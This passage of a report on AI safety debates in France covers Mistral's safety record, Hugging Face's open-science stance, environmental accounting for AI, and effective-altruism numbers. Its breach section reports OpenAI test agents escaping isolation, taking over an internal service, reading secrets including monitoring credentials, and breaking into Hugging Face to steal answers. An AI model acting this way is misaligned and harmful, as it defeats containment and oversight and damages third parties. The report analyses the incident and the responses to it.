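Mensch sat on the AI Commission of 2023–2024, and his scepticism dates from at least that period. In April 2024 he said he did not believe in artificial general intelligence and called the American fascination with it "very religious", according to Hogg (2024). His argument has since focused more on his competitors.

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he told *Le Monde* and the radio station France Inter that warnings from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were mostly "distraction tactics". He thought the extreme risks were still science fiction. He said the real danger was that AI assistants would influence how huge numbers of people think and vote, and that the people talking about extreme risks controlled those assistants.

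In June Mensch accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "marketing de la peur" (marketing of fear). franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reports his view that they wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up. He is partly right, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral had five people working on compliance, which was irritating but manageable, and that the same burden would scare off new founders. But he was complaining about overlapping rules on data, copyright and AI. The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to models that a new start-up could rarely afford to train, so they mostly burden the companies he accuses of wanting a monopoly.

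The inquiry also asked Mensch about Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its hacking abilities. He answered that such abilities had been growing steadily and predictably for six months in every company's models. He said Mistral's models could find all the vulnerabilities that people had credited Mythos with finding. Finding a flaw after someone else has published it can be much easier than discovering it, so this is weak evidence that Mistral's models are as good as Mythos. If they are, Mistral has the same reasons as Anthropic to test its models carefully before release.

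He then said that France could not possibly let Mythos scan the army's code. This is consistent with dismissing Anthropic's warnings if he only meant that Anthropic exaggerates how unusual its model is. But he was using the power of these models to argue for buying French ones while describing Anthropic's warnings about that power as marketing.

By September the accusation had changed again. *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) reports a CNBC interview in which Mensch said the American safety debate had been a cover for some competitors' negligence. He said companies need systems to contain agents with many tools, which "can go and do things that you do not expect", but Mistral had no plans to slow down.

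A charge of negligence differs from a charge of distraction because it assumes the danger is real. Mensch could reply, much as Jordan and LeCun do, that escaped agents are industrial accidents and extinction is still science fiction. Even so, he now accepts that capable agents can behave in ways their makers did not expect, which is the starting premise of many safety researchers.

The day before the interview, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards. The cancellation is hard to explain as marketing, because withholding a finished product loses revenue. It does fit the charge of negligence, since a more careful company might not have built a model it couldn't release.

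### What Mensch does worry about

Apart from manipulation, Mensch worries about the concentration of AI in a few companies, a theme of his New Delhi speech (Business Today, *AI Will Change How The Economy Is Run*, 2026). Chougule reports him saying the biggest risk is people becoming lazy and complacent. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral had about ten designers working on how people and machines interact, partly because users think less as the machine does more for them.

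Mensch's economic forecast at the inquiry was as alarming as many warnings from San Francisco. He expected AI to destroy or rapidly change jobs, drive up electricity prices and increase Europe's trade deficit in services fivefold within five years. He called the situation "explosive" and potentially revolutionary. He also feared that a foreign supplier could cut off essential services. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a similar event in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The order supports Mensch's case for European models, and it also shows that at least one government took a new model's dangers seriously enough to stop its sale.

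Mensch has a commercial interest in this ranking of risks, just as he says his rivals have in theirs. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, points out that Mensch's case against closed AI providers "ends at Mistral's door". A customer who fears dependence or an American oligopoly can buy from Mistral, and one who fears runaway agents can use its monitoring tools, but a fear of extinction would be a reason to slow Mistral down. This commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, and dependence on American suppliers is a real problem for France. He has also been willing to debate the other side, and the French think tank Ifri invited him to discuss systemic risks with Geoffrey Hinton.

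### Mistral's safety record

Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral has a safety and security team. The team works to make the code that models write more secure, and gives customers tools to check what their applications are doing. This is sensible work for a company that sells agents to banks and manufacturers, but it does more to protect customers from their own agents than to protect the public from customers who intend harm.

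Mensch said Mistral tells the armed forces ministry how reliable its tools are but claims no say over how the army uses them, because the army has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. In RTÉ's *Mistral CEO rejects Pope Leo's AI criticism*, he answers the Pope's objections to military AI by arguing that Europe needs its own tools to deter rivals. Anthropic, by contrast, lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute.

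At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral joined 15 other companies in promising to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. In such a framework, a company sets out which dangers it will test for, what results would be intolerable and what it would do about them. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, reports that Mistral also signed the EU's code of practice, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A week before announcing that it would sign, Mistral had joined other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act.

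The code's safety chapter requires companies to identify, assess, reduce and report serious risks throughout a model's life, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Mistral would have to send its safety framework to the Commission but could keep much of it confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the framework is good. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, was still telling Mistral to publish a full framework 16 months after the Seoul deadline.

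The institute's index is the most detailed comparison of Mistral with its rivals. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table gives each company's overall score, out of 4.3, and its grades in four of the areas.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
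| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

Mistral also got an F for governance and a D- for sharing information. The institute says Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk and have no stated strategy for controlling or aligning advanced AI.

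Part of the index measures how close a company is to the AI safety community. Its indicators include whether the company's leaders endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether the company answered the institute's survey. Neither is good evidence of how safe a model is. Mistral didn't answer the survey, but that alone is unlikely to explain its position, because Alibaba didn't answer either and scored almost the same as Z.ai, which did.

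The grade for current harms is harder to dismiss, because it relies partly on standard tests of how models behave, and the institute calls Mistral's results weak. In May 2025 the American company Enkrypt AI reported that two Mistral models were 18 to 40 times more likely than leading competitors to produce dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Enkrypt sells AI safety tools, so it benefits from alarming results, but its finding is consistent with the institute's. Such failings can do less harm in weaker models, but that excuse will no longer apply to Mistral if Mensch is right that it will soon catch up.

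## Why did Hugging Face choose open science over warnings of extinction?

Hugging Face, like Mistral, has French founders and a commercial interest in open models. It has also employed some of the AI industry's best-known critics, who wanted outsiders to be able to inspect AI systems and worried most about the people those systems already harm. Warnings of extinction often come with calls to restrict access to powerful models, which would hurt the company's business and make inspection harder.

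### A company built on sharing

Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded Hugging Face in 2016 to make a chatbot for teenagers. Programmers were more interested in the software the founders had published, and the company became a website where anyone can share AI models and datasets. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* calls it New York-based, while TIME calls it Paris-based.

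Hugging Face lets people download public models for free and charges for private storage, computing power and support. By July 2026 these services brought in more than $100 million a year, according to *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). The company has more to sell when people share more. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* reports that users added almost four petabytes of data in one week that summer, more than six times the weekly figure in December.

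Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, argues that open models keep a few large companies from controlling AI. He also told TIME that Hugging Face can enforce community standards that stop harmful models from spreading. The company can delete a model's page, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

### The ethics researchers

Margaret Mitchell, the company's chief ethics scientist, used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team. She and her colleague Timnit Gebru say Google forced them out after they argued in a 2020 paper that large language models entrench inequality. Google said it fired Mitchell for breaking its code of conduct. She told TIME that she worries less about the technology than about the culture of the companies behind it, which exclude women and people of colour and then claim to align AI with human values.

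In *Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell* (2023), a statement to Democrats in the US Congress, Mitchell said that people who have suffered discrimination are often the best at recognising new risks. This is plausible for harms with a long history, such as bias in a hiring tool, but nobody has lived through losing control of an advanced AI. She also argued that developers should decide what a system is for before they build it, and that models made for one task are easier to align with human values than "general" ones. That argument applies to catastrophes too, since a model that can only transcribe speech will not break into another company's systems.

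Sasha Luccioni, who led Hugging Face's work on AI and climate, objected to the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The blog Birchtree quotes her calling it "essentially misdirection" towards hypothetical harms. She wanted companies to disclose more about their training data and their models' capabilities, and she wanted laws on where and when people could use language models. Giada Pistilli, a philosopher, does use the term "AI safety", and on her Hugging Face profile she describes one of its hardest problems as protecting people from harm without undermining their agency.

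The team did address loss of control, however. In February 2025 Mitchell, Luccioni, Pistilli and Avijit Ghosh published "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed", which All Tech Is Human discussed in *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*. They argued that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a Soviet missile attack and people had to work out that it wasn't real. Many safety researchers would agree with all of this. Autonomous agents broke into the company's own systems 17 months after the paper came out.

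Luccioni has since left the team to co-found the Sustainable AI Group (Goldman, 2026), and Pistilli now works on model behaviour at Mistral.

### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience, a year-long project that began in May 2021, was Hugging Face's clearest alternative to secretive AI development. OpenAI was keeping the weights of GPT-3 private at the time, and Hugging Face and the managers of the Jean Zay supercomputer wanted to build a model of the same size in the open. More than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries signed up, and French public bodies provided computing time worth about €3 million.

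The result, BLOOM, came out in July 2022. It had 176 billion parameters and handled 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Luccioni and two colleagues measured its carbon footprint.

Pistilli, who was writing her doctorate at Sorbonne University and a CNRS laboratory (Polytechnique Insights, *Giada Pistilli*), coordinated the project's ethical charter. People from so many countries were unlikely to agree on one moral theory, so the charter listed values they could share, such as openness, inclusivity, reproducibility and multilingualism.

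Yacine Jernite, now head of machine learning and society at Hugging Face, coordinated work on the data, according to the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Yacine Jernite*. Developers usually took most of their text from the web without asking anyone. BigScience's volunteers chose and documented sources in languages they knew. These sources supplied 62% of the text, and a web crawl supplied the rest. The volunteers also designed a system in which organisations in different countries would keep control of their own data and set conditions for its use, but implemented only part of it.

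The licence let anyone download BLOOM but prohibited certain uses, such as giving medical advice, passing off its text as human writing, and making fully automated decisions that damaged someone's legal rights. Anyone who built on the model had to pass these restrictions on. Nothing in the model enforced them, so a hospital's lawyers would take the licence seriously but a fraudster working under a false name could ignore it.

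Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow worked the same way in BigCode, a project to build models that write programs. Programmers could check whether its training data included their code and ask to have it removed. But BLOOM did worse in English than some closed models of similar size, and few companies adopted it. Meta's Llama models soon attracted far more users. Mistral released its first model in 2023 with almost no restrictions on use and little information about its training data. People increasingly called a model "open" if they could download it, even if they couldn't find out how its developers had made it or take part in making it.

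BigScience probably affected French attitudes to risk more than BLOOM's modest performance suggests. It gave French researchers and public institutions a prominent example of responsible AI that focused on languages, data and documentation without drawing on the safety community's ideas about catastrophe. But the two communities overlapped. Members of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that also built open models, took part in BigScience. One of EleutherAI's founders, Connor Leahy, now works for Control AI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

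### The breach of July 2026

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards to find out what the agents could do, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Event |
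|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training, stuck on a spreadsheet task, tries to reach the internet and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but staff on call let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
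| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

The agents were looking for answers to the test. They ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, saw some internal data and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models on its site. The agents also got into OpenAI's infrastructure. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

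Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also arranged for two organisations from the safety community, METR and Redwood Research, to review the models' behaviour, according to OpenAI (2026).

Michael Jordan and Yann LeCun both centred their dismissals of the incident on what OpenAI had asked its agents to do, which these accounts help to settle. The test instructions did tell the models to attack, using complex methods. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that people had also decided to switch off the safeguards. But the agents' task was to exploit flaws in test software, and nobody had told them to steal the answers from another company. The agent that tried to reach the internet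 in May wasn't taking a hacking test. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, and Constantin reports that the company found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Jordan was therefore right that OpenAI had encouraged its agents, but some of that encouragement was accidental, and safety researchers expect many alignment failures to begin that way.

### Different lessons

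Hugging Face needed to find out quickly what the intruder had done. Its staff first gave the records of the attack to leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. The analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and it sent no stolen passwords outside the company.

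Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its leaders went further. Delangue told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models had let the company work "without asking anyone's permission". Wolf wrote that defenders need nearly the best tools within hours or even minutes.

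The refusals are good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defence, but opening up the most powerful models isn't the only remedy. Developers can vet defenders in advance and give them versions that refuse less. OpenAI has such a programme and added Hugging Face to it after the breach. Access before the breach would have prevented the refusals, though Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive records to another company.

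Safety researchers were more interested in why the attack had happened. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, said in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that OpenAI hadn't contained this model and that future ones would be much more powerful. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune (2026) that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists still didn't know how to prevent one. Giving the defenders a better model would have reduced the damage, but it would not have made OpenAI's agents less likely to attack.

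Some of the criticism was about ordinary engineering. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited safety systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that an environment connected to a software download service was never truly sealed, whereas nuclear operators often physically disconnect critical systems. An anonymous OpenAI employee said that the company didn't monitor models during testing by default.

Delangue and many safety researchers also agree about disclosure. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he wants companies to be required to report any cyberattack by an AI agent, and asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. METR called for independent investigations when agents misbehave, The Decoder reports. The law required little of this. New laws in California and New York cover only incidents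 that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to Booth.

### Should anyone be able to download a powerful model?

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without its developer's consent, and much safety research, including interpretability work, depends on such access. Open models also give customers an alternative to a handful of suppliers. The American government could suspend Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but no government could suspend a model that a French hospital had already downloaded.

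But safety researchers fear that same permanence. After the breach, OpenAI could lock away the model responsible. Fortune (2026) notes that a model able to copy itself elsewhere would mean a bigger loss of control. People have already copied open-weight models, and Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, adds that finding and destroying every copy is almost impossible. Forkast reports that in May 2026 investigators stripped the safeguards from major open-weight models in minutes.

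There may be little time to prepare. Perrigo estimated that open models were three to six months behind the closed ones involved in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol became widely available on 9 July, so on that estimate anyone could download an equally capable model by January 2027 at the latest.

Mitchell doubts that open models do more harm than good overall. She told TIME that a malicious user still needs a social network or similar service, which can have safeguards, to reach large numbers of people. This is a good argument about disinformation, but a hacker needs only one vulnerable target. A model's size is a more general obstacle to misuse. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish releasing a model from giving people practical access to it, which also depends on computing power and technical skill. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.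 At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, though a criminal group could rent the machines. Jernite wrote the 2025 paper with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, among others. The center published the statement on extinction, so the two communities can work together on this question.

Delangue compares model weights to steel. Governments crash-test cars, he says, but don't ask steelmakers to guarantee that nobody will build anything dangerous with their steel. He would regulate applications, and to some extent the companies that host models, but not the weights. Arthur Mensch makes a similar argument when he compares AI models to programming languages. The Next Web points out that Delangue's argument serves Hugging Face's business. The steel comparison works for a model that needs a lot of further development before it can do harm.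 A model that can already break into a company is more like a finished car, and the last chance to test it is before release.

In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed such tests for both open and closed models above a certain level of capability, and said he opposed a ban on open weights. In *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Robert Trager of Oxford University told Kahn and Forlini (2026) that governments were more likely to restrict open models than to encourage them. In his view, a government that takes such tools away from defenders must then protect them itself. To do that, France would need its own capable defensive model or would have to rely on the American companies whose models had refused to help Hugging Face.

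## Does environmental cost compete with safety as a priority in France?

Environmental work has taken little money from AI safety in France, but it has probably taken some attention. It gives companies and officials another way to act responsibly on AI, with support from a ministry and figures they can publish. Neither concern has much slowed the country's plans for new data centres.

### From digital footprints to frugal AI

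In November 2021 parliament passed a law to reduce the environmental footprint of digital technology. The law led the telecoms regulator Arcep and several other public bodies to publish an eco-design guide in 2024. Its non-binding recommendations cover all digital services and include keeping them usable on older phones so that people replace their phones less often.

The ecology ministry wanted guidance specific to AI, and more than 100 people from organisations such as Orange, Thales and the CEA worked on it with AFNOR, the national standards body, in the first half of 2024. AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale* distinguishes efficiency, which means using fewer resources to reach a fixed result, from frugality, which means settling for a result that is good enough. A company is being efficient if it compresses its customer-service chatbot, and frugal if it replaces the chatbot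 with a searchable page of answers.

Before calling an AI service frugal, a developer has to show that no option that uses fewer resources would do the same job. The developer, supplier and customer must all follow good practices and have asked whether the need is compatible with planetary limits, such as those on climate change and fresh water. The document offers 31 practices, including reusing trained models and deciding in advance what would justify retraining one. Contributors voted on which practices save the most because nobody had measured the savings. Compliance is voluntary, and the document is not a French standard.

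Companies can join the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI without accepting any limit on their emissions or the size of their models. France launched the coalition at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with two United Nations agencies, the Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union. It began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The coalition describes itself as a "flexible, inclusive platform" for joint projects.

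### How to measure a footprint

AFNOR's method calculates the yearly footprint of an AI system as *ax + b + cy*, where *a* is the footprint of one answer and *x* is the number of answers in a year. The term *b* is the fixed footprint, which includes training and failed training runs. The footprint of retraining the model once is *c*, and *y* is the number of times it is retrained.

To work out each term, the developer starts with the electricity the chips use and adds a share for cooling and other equipment. The developer then multiplies the total by the grid's carbon intensity (emissions per kilowatt-hour) to get the emissions from electricity. AFNOR prefers the carbon intensity for the data centre's location to the one for the supplier's contract, so a company can't make a coal-powered data centre look clean by signing a contract for wind power.

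Manufacturing the hardware also causes emissions, which the developer spreads over the equipment's working life. A model that occupies a server for one month of its six-year life accounts for 1/72 of that server's manufacturing emissions. Data centres use water for cooling, and power stations use water to generate the electricity. AFNOR recommends counting both.

### BLOOM and Mistral Large 2

The carbon footprint of BLOOM, which BigScience trained in France, is unusually well documented. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) calculated that the chips used to train it consumed 433,196 kilowatt-hours over 118 days. French electricity emitted about 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, so powering the chips produced 24.7 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, a unit that combines all greenhouse gases. Idle servers, cooling and networks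 added 14.6 tonnes and manufacturing the equipment added 11.2, for a total of 50.5 tonnes.

The French grid greatly reduced BLOOM's training emissions. OpenAI's GPT-3, a model of almost the same size, took three times as much electricity to train but caused 20 times the emissions, because the grid it used emitted 429 grams per kilowatt-hour. On that grid, the electricity for BLOOM's chips would have caused about 186 tonnes of emissions instead of 24.7.

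The total also depends on what one includes, rising from 50.5 to about 124 tonnes with all of BigScience's other experiments. Luccioni and her colleagues assumed that making each chip emitted 150 kilograms, but a French research tutorial by InExtenso (2024) puts the figure at 330, which would add about four tonnes to BLOOM's training. Outsiders can make much larger errors. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated 220 tonnes for BLOOM because of its assumptions about the training location and electricity source.

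Mistral published an environmental audit of its model Mistral Large 2 in July 2025. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the audit with ADEME, the state's agency for ecological transition, using AFNOR's method. Two other consultancies reviewed it. The table compares the results in Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) with those for BLOOM.

| | BLOOM | Mistral Large 2 |
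|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 176 billion | 123 billion |
| Main emissions figure | 50.5 tonnes | 20,400 tonnes |
| What it covers | Final training, idle equipment, making servers and chips | Training, apparently some use, making hardware and other upstream emissions |
| Water | Not measured | 281,000 cubic metres |
| One answer | About 1.5 g, on American servers | 1.14 g and 45 ml of water for 400 tokens, excluding the user's device |

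Mistral's main emissions figure is about 400 times BLOOM's, although its model is smaller. Longer training and dirtier electricity probably explain much of the difference, but it is hard to tell what the figure includes. Mistral presents it both as the footprint of training and as the total as of January 2025 "after 18 months of usage", although the model had been out for only six months by then. TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?* reports that training and use together caused 85.5% of the emissions, so the total seems to include some use. Mistral thinks companies should have to publish their figures for training and for a single answer, but could keep the share due to use private.

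### Ten million answers a day

Suppose Mistral's chatbot gives ten million 400-token answers a day. At 1.14 grams each, they would emit about 4,160 tonnes a year and take nearly five years to match the audit's 20,400 tonnes. At 49 million answers a day, it would take one year. Ten million answers a day would also consume about 164,000 cubic metres of water a year, more than half of the audit's 281,000, so water use would match the audit's figure sooner than emissions would.

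If the 20,400 tonnes include some emissions from use, training emitted less, and use would overtake it sooner. The footprint of an answer also depends on how busy the servers are. When Luccioni and her colleagues ran BLOOM for 18 days, about three-quarters of the energy went to keeping the model ready, whether or not anyone was using it.

Answer length matters even more. If emissions rise in proportion to length, an AI agent that writes 40,000 tokens to complete a task would emit about 114 grams. Ten million such tasks a day would match the audit's main figure in 18 days.

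### Data centres and the rebound effect

France's low-carbon electricity is a good argument for building data centres there, and the government has used it. At the summit where France launched the coalition, President Macron announced plans for €109 billion of private investment in AI, much of it for data centres. The state-owned electricity company EDF is preparing the sites of old fossil-fuel power stations to host data centres, according to La Lettre's *EDF prépare ses terrains pour les data centers* (2026).

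Data-centre projects had reserved 5 gigawatts of grid capacity at the end of 2024 and almost 21 by October 2026. Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026) takes these figures from The Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate. Developers may never build some of these projects. *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France* (Loupia, 2026) reports that such "phantom projects" can hold up the queue for grid connections, which take up to nine years in the most crowded areas around Paris.

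French data centres could use 80 terawatt-hours of electricity a year in 2035 and 120 in 2050 if developers build most of what they have reserved, according to The Shift Project's *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026). The whole country now uses about 450. France currently produces more electricity than it needs, but The Shift Project calls relying on this surplus "un pari très risqué" (a very risky bet). The surplus could disappear by 2035 as transport, heating and factories switch to electricity. The note's main author, Pauline Denis, writes that the consequences for the energy transition could be "délétères" (harmful), and that French electricity exports reduce emissions abroad when they replace power from fossil fuels. A new data centre near Paris could therefore cause a foreign gas plant to run for longer, and a calculation based on 57 grams per kilowatt-hour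 would not include those emissions.

More efficient AI might not solve the problem, because of the rebound effect. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power was worth using for more purposes. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for this effect: efficiency improves, and demand is elastic, meaning it rises a lot when the price falls. Suppose engineers halve the electricity needed for each answer. If people then ask for one and a half times as many answers, total use falls by a quarter, but if they ask for three times as many, it rises by half.

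Past experience partly supports both sides. According to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026), data centres' workload grew by 340% while their energy use grew by only 20% to 70%. Efficiency offset most of the growth in work, although it may also have caused some of it. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) finds a rebound in AI highly plausible, but acknowledges that similar warnings during the dot-com boom proved wrong. A review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), describes environmental research on such effects as limited and mostly conceptual. The best-documented case comes from Meta, which, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), found that its electricity demand for AI kept rising because efficiency gains encouraged new uses.

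Frugality, unlike efficiency, could prevent a rebound effect, because it starts with the question of whether anyone needs the service. But AFNOR acknowledges that its list of good practices does not account for rebound effects.

### Does frugality crowd out safety?

Environmental cost shows little sign of competing with safety in French public budgets. Of the seven AI schemes officials presented to companies in 2026, two were for trustworthy AI and one for frugal AI. The state lists INESIA under the same heading as some environmental projects, so it could compete with them for money in the future. But French research programmes were already neglecting alignment several years before AFNOR defined frugal AI.

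Other governments also pursue both AI safety and environmental sustainability. Britain runs one of the largest AI safety institutes, and *France, UNEP and ITU announced coalition for environmentally sustainable artificial intelligence* (Digital Policy Alert, 2025) lists it among the coalition's countries.

Competition for attention is more plausible. Luccioni, like Villani's team before her, has treated environmental harm as a real problem and catastrophe as a hypothetical one. AFNOR's document leaves out ethics and refers readers to the relevant authorities' guidance on security. This is a sensible division of labour, but a developer could follow all 31 of its practices without asking whether a model might help someone attack a hospital.

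Mistral's behaviour is the best evidence that environmental concerns displace safety. It published its environmental audit five months after its promised deadline for a safety framework, and it still hadn't published a full framework in June 2026. Mistral wrote of "a collective responsibility" to reduce environmental impacts, while Mensch called warnings of extreme risks a distraction. The audit also suited its business. Mistral suggested that public buyers consider model size and efficiency, which would help it because its models are smaller than its main rivals', but a safety framework might oblige it to delay a product. Still, the audit probably didn't take staff away from safety, since outside consultants did much of the work.

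France's environmental experts also have their own network. The engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici co-founded Carbone 4 and founded The Shift Project, whose staff contributed to AFNOR's document. Like certification, the network offers young engineers who worry about the future a career outside the AI safety community.

Environmental work can also help safety researchers, most directly through disclosure. BLOOM's footprint study reports 1.08 million hours of computing on a chip that Nvidia rates at up to 312 trillion operations per second. Training therefore took at most about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth of the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A regulator could use the same arithmetic to check a company's claims about a much larger model.

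AFNOR also wants suppliers to anticipate unforeseen uses, keep measuring how people use a service, and consider withdrawing it if actual use differs too much from what was planned. An evaluator of dangerous models would ask for similar monitoring. AFNOR's wider programme of AI standards covers both frugal AI and people's ability to take back control at critical moments, according to conference slides posted online by ATEE (2025), a French association for energy and the environment.

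Smaller models improve safety in some ways but not in others. Frugality favours models built for one job, which have fewer dangerous abilities. But efficiency can make the safety problem worse, because it lets more people train and run a capable model. A dangerous model might also need too little computation to reach the AI Act's threshold.

Safety tests use electricity too, but the conflict with environmental goals is small. At Mistral's figure of 1.14 grams per answer, a million test answers would emit 1.14 tonnes, about 0.006% of the audit's main figure. Mistral AI also finds that a model's impact is roughly proportional to its size, so checking every answer with a second model a tenth as large would add only about 10% to the emissions from use.

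A limit on computing power would do the most for both the environment and AI safety, by cutting emissions and slowing the development of more capable models. AFNOR suggests that organisations set carbon budgets for their projects, and a government could set similar budgets for large training runs. A French limit alone would have little effect on AI worldwide, because companies could train their models elsewhere. The Shift Project estimates that data centres abroad already account for 60% of the electricity used for French digital activity. The French government is in any case trying to attract more computing power.

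## Why did effective altruism and rationalism stay small in France?

France has fewer effective altruists per head than Britain, the Netherlands or Switzerland. Readers of LessWrong, the rationalist forum, are also rarer in France than in Britain, though that gap has narrowed. The usual explanations are language, the state, elite schools, philosophy, money and dislike of California. Most of these look weaker when France is compared with a country that shares the trait but has a larger movement. The number of people organising the movement seems to matter more.

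### Counting members

Neither movement keeps a membership list, so the best figures come from voluntary surveys. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 13.5% of respondents lived in Britain, 7.0% in Germany and 5.8% in the Netherlands, which ranked fourth. France ranked lower, so its share was at most 5.8%.

The table takes these shares as respondents per 1,000 worldwide and divides them by each country's population in millions. Germany had 70 of every 1,000 respondents and has about 83.5 million inhabitants, which gives 0.8. The Swiss figure is older and comes from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which had at least 30 respondents in Switzerland out of roughly 2,000.

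| Country | Effective altruists per million, for every 1,000 respondents | LessWrong respondents, 2024 | LessWrong respondents per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 3.2 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Britain | 2.0 | 19 | 0.27 |
| Switzerland | More than 1.5 (2020) | At most 2 | At most 0.22 |
| Germany | 0.8 | 16 | 0.19 |
| France | At most 0.8 | 12 | 0.17 |

Even the highest possible figure for France is less than half the British figure and about a quarter of the Dutch one. France may have caught up with Germany by 2024, but in 2020 Germany had 7% of respondents and France had at most 4%.

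Conference attendance follows a similar pattern. *Number of EAs per capita by country*, a discussion on the movement's forum, lists 675 people from Britain, 214 from the United States, 95 from Germany and 61 from the Netherlands at the movement's 2024 London conference. France was outside the top four, so at most 61 people came from there. That is at most 0.9 per million inhabitants, compared with 3.4 for the Netherlands, even though Paris is closer to London by train than Amsterdam is.

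The LessWrong survey numbers are so small that a few active readers could change the countries' ranking. The 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveys together received 73 responses from Britain, 64 from Germany and 35 from France, though many people answered more than once. France had about half as many responses per head as Britain and two-thirds as many as Germany.

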